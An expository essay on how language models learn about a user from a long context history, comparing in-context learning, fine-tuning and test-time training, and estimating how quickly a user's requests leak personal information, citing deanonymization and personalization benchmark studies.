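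Suppose the engineer mentions at nine in the morning that she won't accept welds, and by four in the afternoon the design assistant has written "join the two flanges with". The query at "with" can match keys from the morning's message, and the values from that message can make "bolts" more probable and "a weld" less so. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are the same at both times. Only the stored keys and values are new, and they disappear with the context. (In a real model, many attention steps in many layers share this work.)

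This explains how an old message can affect a new answer, but not why the effect should amount to learning. Researchers have proposed two main explanations, one drawn from probability theory and the other from how training works.

### Learning as inference about the user

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers the first explanation. Training documents tend to stick to a theme. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers the kind of document early. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. When a prompt describes Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 can infer that the concept is nationality and gives "Polish" the highest probability.

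If the hidden property is the kind of person who is writing, the same reasoning gives a formula for predictions about a user:

p(y | history) = Σ p(y | u) p(u | history)

The sum runs over the possible users u. p(u | history) is the probability that the writer is user u given everything so far, and p(y | u) is the probability of the next piece of text y if the writer is user u. The original formula has concepts in place of users and also lets y depend directly on the prompt.

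Suppose one engineer in ten avoids welds. Engineers who avoid them reject nine in ten welded designs, and other engineers reject three in ten. Before the design assistant has any evidence about its user, the probability that she will reject a welded design is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. She then rejects three in a row. Each rejection is three times as likely from someone who avoids welds, so the odds that she avoids them rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. The probability that she will reject a fourth is now 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. This example does not show how fast such evidence builds up in real requests.

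Xie and colleagues' proof relies on the same repeated multiplication. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio of the probability θ gives each example to the probability the right concept gives it. As n grows, r settles below zero, so θ's relative weight shrinks exponentially and the right concept comes to dominate the prediction.

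The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit tokens. It also assumes that the language model has learned that mixture exactly, that the mixture includes the right concept, and that the examples distinguish this concept from the others. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. An engineer whose habits resemble nobody's in the training text would violate one of the proof's assumptions, and the model might then settle on the nearest familiar type of engineer.

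In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes themselves, so the language models had probably never seen them. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the language models' internal activity with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

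To check that the models used these probabilities, Balcells and colleagues also edited the models' internal activity. Inserting unrelated probabilities made the predictions much worse, while edits that kept the correct probabilities did little harm. The researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, and even then the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. People are also far more complicated than a process with a few hidden states.

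*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the Bayesian account. Falck and colleagues considered data whose order doesn't matter, such as the results for patients in a drug trial. If a model invents results for more patients and reads them back, it has gained no information, so its predictions should stay the same on average. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. In some settings the predictions drifted as the invented sequences grew longer, and the models' uncertainty did not fall with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

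Part of this objection matters less for a user's history, where order carries information. An engineer who rejected welds in January and accepts them in June has probably changed her mind, so the assistant should give June more weight. The drift is more worrying, because a chat history includes the assistant's own replies. If the assistant guesses that she dislikes castings and says so in a reply, it could later treat that guess as evidence.

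Newer models can come much closer to Bayes' rule when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify invented proteins from a series of measurements and compared their stated probabilities with the correct ones. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke Bayes' rule. Reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. The predictive formula therefore roughly describes how a model reads a history in passing, and more accurately describes what it can do when it reasons about the history explicitly.

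### Context as a temporary change of weights

The second explanation is that reading examples has the same effect as a brief round of training. Training usually works by gradient descent, which measures the model's error and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied this with linear regression, in which a learner sees pairs of inputs x and outputs y and has to find a matrix W that makes Wx close to y. One step of gradient descent changes W by

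ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where N is the number of pairs and η sets the size of the step. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights for a simplified attention layer that reads the pairs and shifts its prediction for a new x by exactly ΔW x. The layer's own weights stay fixed throughout. When they trained such layers on many regression problems, the layers either arrived at this solution or behaved very much like it. They expected the finding to "only explain a limited part of a complex process."

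Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent explains much about real language models. The constructed layer needs some matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, whereas the matrices in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, have far fewer zeros. The layers were also trained only on regression, while language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a model's answers. This last argument is weaker against gradient descent on one example at a time, which also depends on order. Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B, found that they changed its outputs differently, and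 concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

A later result avoids these objections by claiming something different. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that for any context there is a change of weights that would produce the same output without the context. Let A(x) be the output of attention when the model sees only the token x, and A(C, x) its output when the context C comes first. The MLP begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix W. Now define

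ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) cancels the denominator and leaves W [A(C, x) − A(x)]. Therefore (W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x), so a block with the changed weights and no context gives the same output as the original block with the context. Dherin and colleagues found that the two versions agreed to about one part in a million in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression.

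The model never computes ΔW, which only describes the context's effect. Because the formula contains x, the equivalent change is different for every token, and in general no single fixed change can reproduce the context's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect by fitting one fixed change to many tokens. In a one-layer model, the approximation became more accurate as they increased the number of tokens from 1 to 100. If this worked in large models, a developer could save the engineer's history as a small edit to the weights, which would remain after her context was cleared.

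The equivalence holds for any text, and even for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't show that reading a history is as useful as training on it. Experiments have to settle whether it is.

### Learning a task from thousands of examples

Researchers could first make this comparison on a large scale in 2024, when context windows became long enough to hold entire training sets. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested versions of Llama 2 and other open models on tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. For a version of Llama 2 that could read 80,000 tokens, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised average accuracy across five datasets by 36.8 percentage points.

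They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same data, either by changing all its weights or by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With few examples, reading them in context generally worked better than LoRA. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most of the datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the window. On the dataset with the most categories, 151, neither kind of fine-tuning ever did better than reading the same number of examples.

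Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) report in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* that Agarwal and colleagues found similar benefits that year on tasks beyond classification, though only with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. More examples generally helped in both studies.

Bertsch and colleagues suspected that the models were mostly looking up similar examples rather than working out a general rule. To check, they restricted attention so that each example could draw only on others nearby, while the test question could still draw on all of them. Performance hardly changed, which would be expected if the model mainly finds the examples most similar to the question and copies their labels. But the model did benefit somewhat from reading each example alongside its neighbours. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points.

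Zou and colleagues measured how much different tasks depend on such lookups. For each task, they removed the 10% of examples most similar to the question, then restored them and removed the 10% least similar. They divided the model's second score by its first. A ratio well above 1 means that the model relied on close matches. Classification tasks had high ratios, while mathematics and summarisation had ratios near 1.

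Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, separates these two groups. The best models did well on lookup tasks up to 64,000 tokens, but on tasks that required learning from all the examples, many models got much worse at only 16,000. Models have improved a great deal since, so those lengths are out of date, but the distinction still applies to a user's history. An assistant can find the thread size that the engineer used in March from one message, but it has to draw on all forty of her rejected designs to work out what they have in common.

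Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when a model has to learn an unfamiliar system of rules. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages made of digits or other symbols, using up to 1,024 sample strings. They then tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, such as strings with a few symbols changed. Fine-tuned models were better at the language they had studied, although a few models came close just by reading the samples. The two methods did equally well on related languages that the models had not studied. Reading was also less reliable, because its results varied widely between models and changed even with the choice of symbols.

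These models were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion weights. Ghosh and colleagues found that larger models got better at learning from context but not from fine-tuning, so the gap may be smaller in today's leading models.

### Learning facts about a person

A user's history mostly contains facts, preferences and corrections rather than a new grammar, and reading works better than retraining for this kind of material. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in context or through fine-tuning. One set of facts named each fictional celebrity before describing them, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model answered almost perfectly with the facts in context, but after fine-tuning it got almost none right because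 it preferred names it had seen as answers during training.

The difference was smaller in other tests. When the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, such as a made-up classification of animals, fine-tuning alone allowed some reversals, though reading still worked better. Reading also worked better for drawing conclusions from pairs of statements. Neither method helped much when the model had to infer a category's properties from a single fact about what it belonged to. In preliminary tests, reading was better even for learning a skill, in this case a made-up mathematical procedure, especially from few examples.

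Fine-tuning matched reading in context in some tests and beat it in others once Lampinen and colleagues expanded the training data. They had a model read the facts and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then trained on these as well. A model trained only on the sentence "the engineer's usual supplier is Harlow Castings" might fail to name a customer of Harlow Castings. Adding the reversed sentence to the training data could fix that, but generating it takes more computation before training.

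In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) compared reading personal histories in context with training on them. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, questions about each person's long history, either with the whole history in context or after training a separate LoRA add-on for that person. They also tested retrieval, which looks up relevant passages for each question, and their own method, LPM, which compresses a history into a small matrix that supplies extra input to the unchanged model.

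| Method | Accuracy on PersonaMem | Accuracy on LoCoMo | Cache per PersonaMem question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 53.3% | 71.1% | 3,648 MB |
| Retrieved passages | 44.5% | 51.4% | 314 MB |
| Fine-tuning for each user (LoRA) | 44.3% | 33.1% | 57 MB |
| LPM | 48.2% | 33.3% | 57 MB |

Reading the whole history in context beat fine-tuning by 9 points on one benchmark and 38 on the other. On PersonaMem, the gap was widest in applying what the model had learned about someone to a new situation, where reading the history scored 59.6% and fine-tuning scored 35.1%. Fine-tuning did better only at suggesting new ideas, where both methods scored poorly.

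This comparison uses a basic kind of fine-tuning. Das and colleagues trained the add-ons to predict the raw text of each history. They did not generate practice questions from it because doing so would be expensive for many users, but Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that such questions would narrow the gap. Length also matters. The PersonaMem histories were only about 32,000 tokens long, and when Das and colleagues used histories of 128,000 tokens, reading the whole history trailed LPM by 14.5% in accuracy. A long history is useful only if the model can still find the relevant information in it, which a larger model might do better.

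### Weights that change during an episode

So far a model has either kept its weights fixed or changed them for good. Test-time training does something in between by changing some of the weights while the model reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every batch of 1,000 tokens, the model measures how well it predicted them and updates some of its weights:

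Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction error over batch i)

The updates change only the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. Tandon and colleagues also changed the original training so that the starting weights W₀ would work well after such updates rather than before them.

With this method, the engineer's assistant could attend directly to only about her last sixteen short exchanges. Anything earlier would affect its answers only through the changed weights. Tandon and colleagues found that a model with three billion weights kept improving as its context grew to 128,000 tokens, just as a model with full attention did. At that length, it ran 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention model. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports a 35-fold speedup at two million tokens.

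The model gains this speed by compressing what it reads, so it loses details. NVIDIA compares test-time training to a person's brain and retrieval to a notepad, and expects the notepad to remain useful for things like a long shopping list. An assistant that learned this way might remember that the engineer dislikes welds but forget the part number of her last pump.

The software can still do a hard reset by discarding the changed weights and reloading W₀. Researchers often call these temporary weights "fast weights". *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) keeps them separate from the slow weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. A developer who says a model has fixed weights may mean only the slow ones, so a reset has to restore the fast ones too.

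The software could also save the fast weights at the end of the day and load them the next morning. The assistant would then keep much of what it had learned about the engineer even if every transcript were gone, so loading the weights would continue the previous day's episode. *ProTTT* (2026) applies test-time training in roughly this way to build a memory of a user and update it as new information arrives.

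### Permanence and cost

Deleting something from the context is easy. If the engineer wants the assistant to forget her remark about a supplier, the calling program can remove that message and any replies that repeat it, then send the rest. Test-time training makes this harder because each update builds on the one before. To remove the remark, the software would have to restore the weights from before she made it and reprocess everything after it. If a developer has retrained the main model on many users' transcripts, reliably removing one person's contribution means going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the training without it.

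Retraining makes knowledge permanent by default. A service can get the same result by storing the transcript and loading it into every new conversation, but somebody has to keep the transcript and pay for the model to read it. Bertsch and colleagues noted that if running cost is the main concern, a model fine-tuned on 4,096 examples may be a better choice than one that reads 1,000 each time. In Das and colleagues' PersonaMem test, reading the whole history took 64 times as much cache memory per question as using a fine-tuned add-on.

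A service that fine-tunes a model for each user has to store the trained parameters and update them as people's preferences change. The LoRA add-ons for PersonaMem's 20 users contained 154 million of these parameters. A new message in the context, by contrast, takes effect at once. Caching also makes it cheap to keep the engineer's history in context, so a company that wants an assistant familiar with her work has little reason to retrain a model for her alone.

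Retraining is still worthwhile when many people need the same skill, such as using the unusual notation at the engineer's firm. It is least necessary for learning about one person, which is the kind of learning that resets are supposed to limit. A company can therefore promise never to train on the engineer's data and still run an assistant that makes good use of months of her history until the episode ends.

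## How fast do a user's requests reveal the user?

A context window may hold months of the engineer's requests, but her hundredth request probably reveals less about her than her first few did. Leakage is information about a user that their requests reveal but the task doesn't need. Resetting the design assistant every evening protects the engineer well if leakage is spread over months, but very little if most of it happens in one morning.

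### Measuring leakage in bits

A fact that is true of a fraction p of people carries −log₂ p bits of information about a person, so each bit halves the number of people that person could be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calculates that a birthday carries 8.51 bits, because about one person in 365 shares it, and a star sign carries 3.58. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion.

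Let U stand for the facts about the engineer that her task doesn't require, such as who employs her or which flaws she tends to miss, and let X stand for her requests. Leakage is the mutual information between them:

I(U; X) = H(U) − H(U | X)

H(U) is the entropy of U, the average number of bits needed to pin it down in advance. H(U | X) is the number still needed after reading the requests. For a series of requests, the chain rule divides the total into what each one adds to those before it:

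I(U; X₁…Xₙ) = Σ I(U; Xᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ₋₁) ≤ H(U)

Facts often overlap, and then the later one adds less. In EFF's example, a star sign adds nothing once someone's birthday is known. If only the month is known to be December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits instead of 3.58. Requests overlap too. If the engineer's use of millimetres already suggests that she works outside the United States, a question about a European grade of steel adds little. The total can never exceed H(U), so her requests can't keep adding information at a constant rate. If they are like repeated draws from the same set of habits, each adds on average no more than the one before.

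Individual cases can break this pattern. A surname and a town may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one family, so whichever comes second reveals more than it would have alone. Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007), who studied anonymous communication systems, pointed out that a new observation can even leave an observer less certain than before, because the guarantee that entropy won't rise holds only on average. The blogger Dynomight adds in *Pseudpocalypse* that an average can hide large differences between people. A few writers could reveal an enormous amount while most reveal almost nothing.

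Suppose the software does a hard reset after every k requests. In the third episode, the context can hold at most I(U; X₂ₖ₊₁…X₃ₖ) of information about the user, which is what the current k requests reveal by themselves. The model can no longer use the earlier requests, even if the engineer has sent thousands, but the company may still have them all in its logs.

### A worked example

Suppose that one engineer in ten used to work in the defence industry, and that each request our engineer sends is 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who did as from someone who didn't. Each request then multiplies the odds by 1.2, just as each rejected weld tripled them in the earlier example. After n requests the odds are

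(1/9) × 1.2ⁿ

| Requests since the last reset | Probability that she worked in defence | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 12 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 25 | 91% | 3.2 |
| 38 | 99% | 3.3 |

Forty requests, made over one working day, are enough for near certainty about the user, even though no single request would arouse suspicion. Most of the information comes early. The first 12 requests supply 2.3 bits, the next 13 supply 0.9, and the 13 after that supply about 0.1. Shortening an episode from 38 requests to 25 would therefore make little difference, but resetting after every five would keep the probability below 22%.

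Real requests don't all point to the same conclusion. Suppose 60% of requests from former defence engineers mention a military standard, compared with 50% of requests from other engineers. A mention multiplies the odds that the user worked in defence by 1.2, but a request without one multiplies them by 0.8. For someone who did work in defence, it would then typically take about 110 requests to reach even odds, instead of the 12 needed if every request mentioned a standard.

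Correlation between requests also slows the process. The engineer might send five requests about each part, where anyone who sent the first would go on to send the other four. Those four add no evidence, so reaching 50% takes 60 requests. A model that treated all 60 as independent would put the probability at 99.98%. Correlated requests can therefore protect a user from a model that accounts for the correlation, but a model that ignores it will be far too confident in a conclusion that may be wrong.

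### Search logs and chat histories

In 2006, AOL, then a large internet provider, published 21,011,340 searches from 657,426 accounts for researchers to use, or about 32 searches per account. The searches covered March to May of that year, according to World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006). AOL had replaced each account's name with a number. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the New York Times report on how user 4417749 was identified as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people named Arnold.

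Arnold had made hundreds of searches over the three months, all linked by the number AOL gave her. If every search had carried a new number, the reporter would have seen one stranger looking for a landscaper in Lilburn and another looking up someone named Arnold. Resetting a model's context after each request separates a user's requests in the same way.

A person used to have to read logs like these. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from what people wrote online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 successor, AutoProfiler, in which four cooperating agents extracted personal attributes with 85 to 92% accuracy. The paper argues that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but at a much lower cost.

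In some later tests, models did better than people. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), six models inferred 12 attributes from online profiles more accurately than human judges did, though the profiles were synthetic and may have contained neater clues than real ones. Personality was harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared three models' judgements with questionnaires from 555 interviews and found that the models had limited ability to infer personality traits. Those models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini, are now well behind the best.

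Studies rarely report leakage in bits, because that requires knowing how likely every possible user is to write every possible request. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) instead gives each simulated user 24 attributes and measures how many a model can correctly infer from an assistant's accumulated record. Accuracy is easier to measure, and tracking it as the record grows still shows when more requests stop improving the model's inferences.

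The best evidence comes from real ChatGPT histories. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their own demographics, then gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, in steps of 5%. The bottom row of the table shows how often someone would be right by always guessing the most common answer.

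| Share of history read | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Most common answer | 43% | 66% | 40% |

The donors had written about a thousand messages each on average, so 5% of a history is about fifty messages, or a little over a day of the engineer's requests. That was enough for most of what the model eventually inferred about gender. Inferring country took more messages, but the second half of the history added only about three points. For these broad traits, a daily reset would have prevented little of this inference.

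Users kept disclosing more specific information. Before removing anything, Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages, and on average the first half of a user's history contained only 52% of that user's disclosures. Some later disclosures would have repeated earlier ones, but others presumably concerned new jobs, illnesses or worries. A person's country, among these four, has an entropy of only about 1.9 bits, so the model can soon learn most of what there is to know about it, but there is far more to learn about the details of someone's life.

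A longer history did not always correct Llama's mistakes. It correctly identified 46% of the women after reading a quarter of their messages and 50% after all of them. Accuracy for Brazilian users fell from 94% to 81%. More evidence would not make an ideal reader less accurate on average, but Llama misinterpreted the evidence. Its written explanations associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners and fluent English with Americans. If a model wrongly treats questions about Linux as evidence that a user is male, more questions about Linux will make it more confident that the user is male.

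### Putting a name to the text

Naming a person takes more information than guessing their gender, but some models can do it from one text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text without web access, other writing samples or a list of candidates. One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

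Given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, Fable 5.2 was right about 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews. This result gives a rough lower limit on leakage in bits. Fano's inequality, which Dynomight applies to authorship, limits the success rate for picking one of N equally likely people:

success rate ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N

With 3,672 names, log₂ N is about 11.8. If each reviewer was about equally likely, a 76% success rate requires I, the information a typical review carried about who wrote it, to be at least about 8 bits. Only a reader who already knows something about how the reviewers write and what they work on can use those bits.

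That prior knowledge matters a great deal. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of new comments on the discussion site Reddit. It was right 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only 2% of the time for people who had not posted there. If the engineer has published nothing under her own name, a model could learn a lot about her from her requests without being able to name her, because its weights would contain nothing to match them with.

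Fable 5.2 could also judge fairly well when to trust its answers. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Older open models are less precise. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B narrowed each anonymous paper to about two possible authors on average, and the true author was among them 61.6% of the time.

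The amount of text a model needs to identify its author varies widely. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that Claude Opus 4.7 needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel but as few as 124 of her eulogy for her mother. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), the model identified the journalist Kelsey Piper, and a friend got the same answer on another computer, so it wasn't reading her account details. Both writers have published a great deal. In *Claude knows who you are*, a less prominent writer counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from subject matter than from style.

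Dynomight estimates that 1,071 words would be enough to identify one of the 490 million people in the English-speaking countries, which takes about 29 bits. The estimate assumes ideal use of every clue and relies on numbers that Dynomight admits to making up. If it were right, the engineer's 75-word requests would add up to 1,071 words in about fourteen messages. Her requests probably show less of her personality than a blog post does, so fourteen is more likely too low than too high.

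A model can link two bodies of text to the same person without knowing that person beforehand. Lermen and colleagues split 9,781 Reddit users' posts into those in a general film forum and those in smaller ones, then had models match the two sets using only the films each user discussed. They set the system to guess only when confident enough that 90% of its guesses would be right. It matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

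This steep rise can happen even if each clue adds less information than the last. Picking one person out of 9,781 takes about 13 bits of information. With fewer bits, many people still match, but a few more can leave only one. A user's request history may therefore seem anonymous for weeks and then identify the user after a few more requests.

With web search, a model can identify a person even if it has never encountered their writing. Lermen and colleagues gave search agents summaries of 338 profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The agents correctly identified 226 people and misidentified 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. These users had all linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to stay hidden.

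### What narrow technical requests give away

The engineer's requests about bolts and alloys contain fewer personal clues than a eulogy. The topic alone is often a weak clue. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language technology and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and was asked to name the author, it was right for 76%.

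A technical subject does not guarantee anonymity, however. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI developers may train models on more of what programmers write. Source code can also reflect its author's habits, and *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tests whether language models can identify who wrote a piece of code.

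The language of a technical text can also hint at the writer's background. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Portuguese was a strong sign that a user was Brazilian. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of one scientific paper partly from British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. The engineer's English could suggest where she learned it, even in a question about thread sizes.

People also volunteer facts about their work. Jobs and education made up a quarter of the personal disclosures that Zaman and Garimella found, more than any other category. For 212 of the Indian users, the model inferred education level with a score of 0.78 from ChatGPT histories and 0.73 from Google searches, where 1 is perfect. Education is only a rough guide to skill, which the engineer may show more directly by what she asks and what she doesn't need to ask.

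If the calling program includes timestamps with her requests, a few days of them could show when she starts work, when she stops for lunch and roughly which time zone she is in. None of these studies tested that, or measured how many narrow engineering requests it takes to infer someone's employer or skill. They used chats, reviews and forum comments, so their results are only a rough guide to how quickly a design assistant's user reveals information about herself.

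Rewriting requests before they reach the model can remove some of the clues, much as Drexler's specification generator would. When Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase a set of private reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon at identifying who wrote them fell from about 41% to about 15%. Paraphrasing protected well-known authors less, and it leaves the content in place.

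The content matters most for the argument about audits. The same design assistant could mistake the engineer for a man, as Llama did with 165 of 360 women, and still learn from her corrections that she checks wall thickness but forgets fatigue life. Studies of age, gender and authorship don't measure how many corrections the assistant would need to learn this.

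## How accurate is the picture a model forms from a long history?

The engineer's requests may show which flaws she overlooks, but a design assistant can learn this only if its model finds the relevant messages and draws the right conclusion from them. A model's effective context length is the length up to which it uses its context reliably, and this is often shorter than its context window. Savant's high RULER score at four million tokens shows that a model can find items testers planted in a very long text. A user's history is harder to use because nothing in it marks which remark will matter months later.

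### What happens as the history grows

PersonaMem, the benchmark Das and colleagues used to compare reading with fine-tuning, consists of multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change over time. Its histories run from 32,000 tokens to a million. In *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave whole histories to Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. It answered 42.2% of the questions correctly with histories of 32,000 tokens and 20.7% with histories of 128,000. At 20,000 tokens a day, the engineer would reach the first length in less than two days and the second in a little over six.

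*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on histories of about 400,000 tokens. The histories are based on a month of anonymised social media activity, with more than a million likes, skips and other actions by 200 users. These users are partly invented, because each one combines the activity of about ten real people with similar interests, and GPT-5.5 used that activity to write all of their posts, private messages, chatbot conversations and calendar entries.

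The best set-up, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent that searched the history with file tools, scored 53.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% with the whole history in its context, which took about 410,000 tokens per question. These overall scores reflect much more than knowledge of the user, because the tasks also include drafting messages, ranking posts for a feed and recognising when to leave personal facts out of an answer. GPT-5.5 with the whole history scored 73% on questions about preferences that had expired, but only 33% on predicting which of 16 posts a user would respond to next.

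Jiang and colleagues also sorted the questions by how far back the earliest supporting evidence lay. Models did best when this evidence was very recent or very old. The good results for old evidence may come from repetition, since a preference that first appeared weeks ago has had more time to come up again. When GPT-5.5 condensed the history into notes of up to 4,096 tokens, 83% of the facts it had recorded were still there at the end, and doubling the limit raised this to 91%. Accuracy still dropped by 7 to 10 points when the evidence was neither very recent nor very old.

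In a long context, a model should therefore pick up a habit that the engineer shows every week more reliably than a remark she made once in April. Such habits may be common, since users kept returning to 77% of the 1,554 sustained interests that Jiang and colleagues traced through the social media data.

The length of a history and the user's wording both affect how well a model follows a preference. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users who revealed their preferences in four ways. Some stated a preference outright, some mentioned it during a conversation, some implied it through tone or metaphor, and some let it emerge from experiences they described over several conversations. The researchers then padded the histories with unrelated chat. In open-ended answers, models followed preferences less well as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000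 tokens, and less well when users implied a preference than when they stated it. Scores also fell when the researchers moved padding to the end of a 142,000-token history, which put the user's hints further from the question.

The decline was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, since most of the other models made little use of preferences in open-ended answers to begin with. At 142,000 tokens, adding one sentence that reminded the GPT-5 models to consider the user's past preferences helped about as much as giving them worked examples or retrieving relevant passages. Some apparent forgetting therefore happens because the model doesn't check the earlier conversation, and a developer can correct it by adding one line to the standing instructions.

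### Facts that come up in unrelated conversations

A question about a user is easiest to answer when the answer is in a past conversation on the same subject. Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*, measured how often this happens in existing benchmarks. They converted questions and past conversations into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In the PersonaMem benchmark, the conversation containing the answer was closer to the question than a randomly chosen conversation 91% of the time. A program that searches by similarity can do well on such questions without working out which facts about the user matter.

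Okite and colleagues built their own benchmark to remove this advantage. A user might ask for a workout routine, which should depend on age, but have revealed their age only through a phrase such as "in my grade" in a conversation about something else. For each of 1,936 questions, the researchers picked the revealing conversations least similar to the question and surrounded them with uninformative conversations as similar to the question as possible. On the 895 hardest questions, a standard similarity search placed a revealing conversation among its top ten results less than 1% of the time.

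They also tested models that read the history directly, using only the user's side of each conversation. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen-3.5-27B gave an answer that suited the user 74.4% of the time when it saw only the relevant conversations. With a few unrelated ones added, about 1,000 tokens in all, the figure fell to 60.3%. With 200 conversations, or 36,530 tokens, it fell to 47.5%, barely above the 46.1% the model scored with no history. The engineer writes about 4,000 tokens a day herself, so she would produce that much text in about nine working days.

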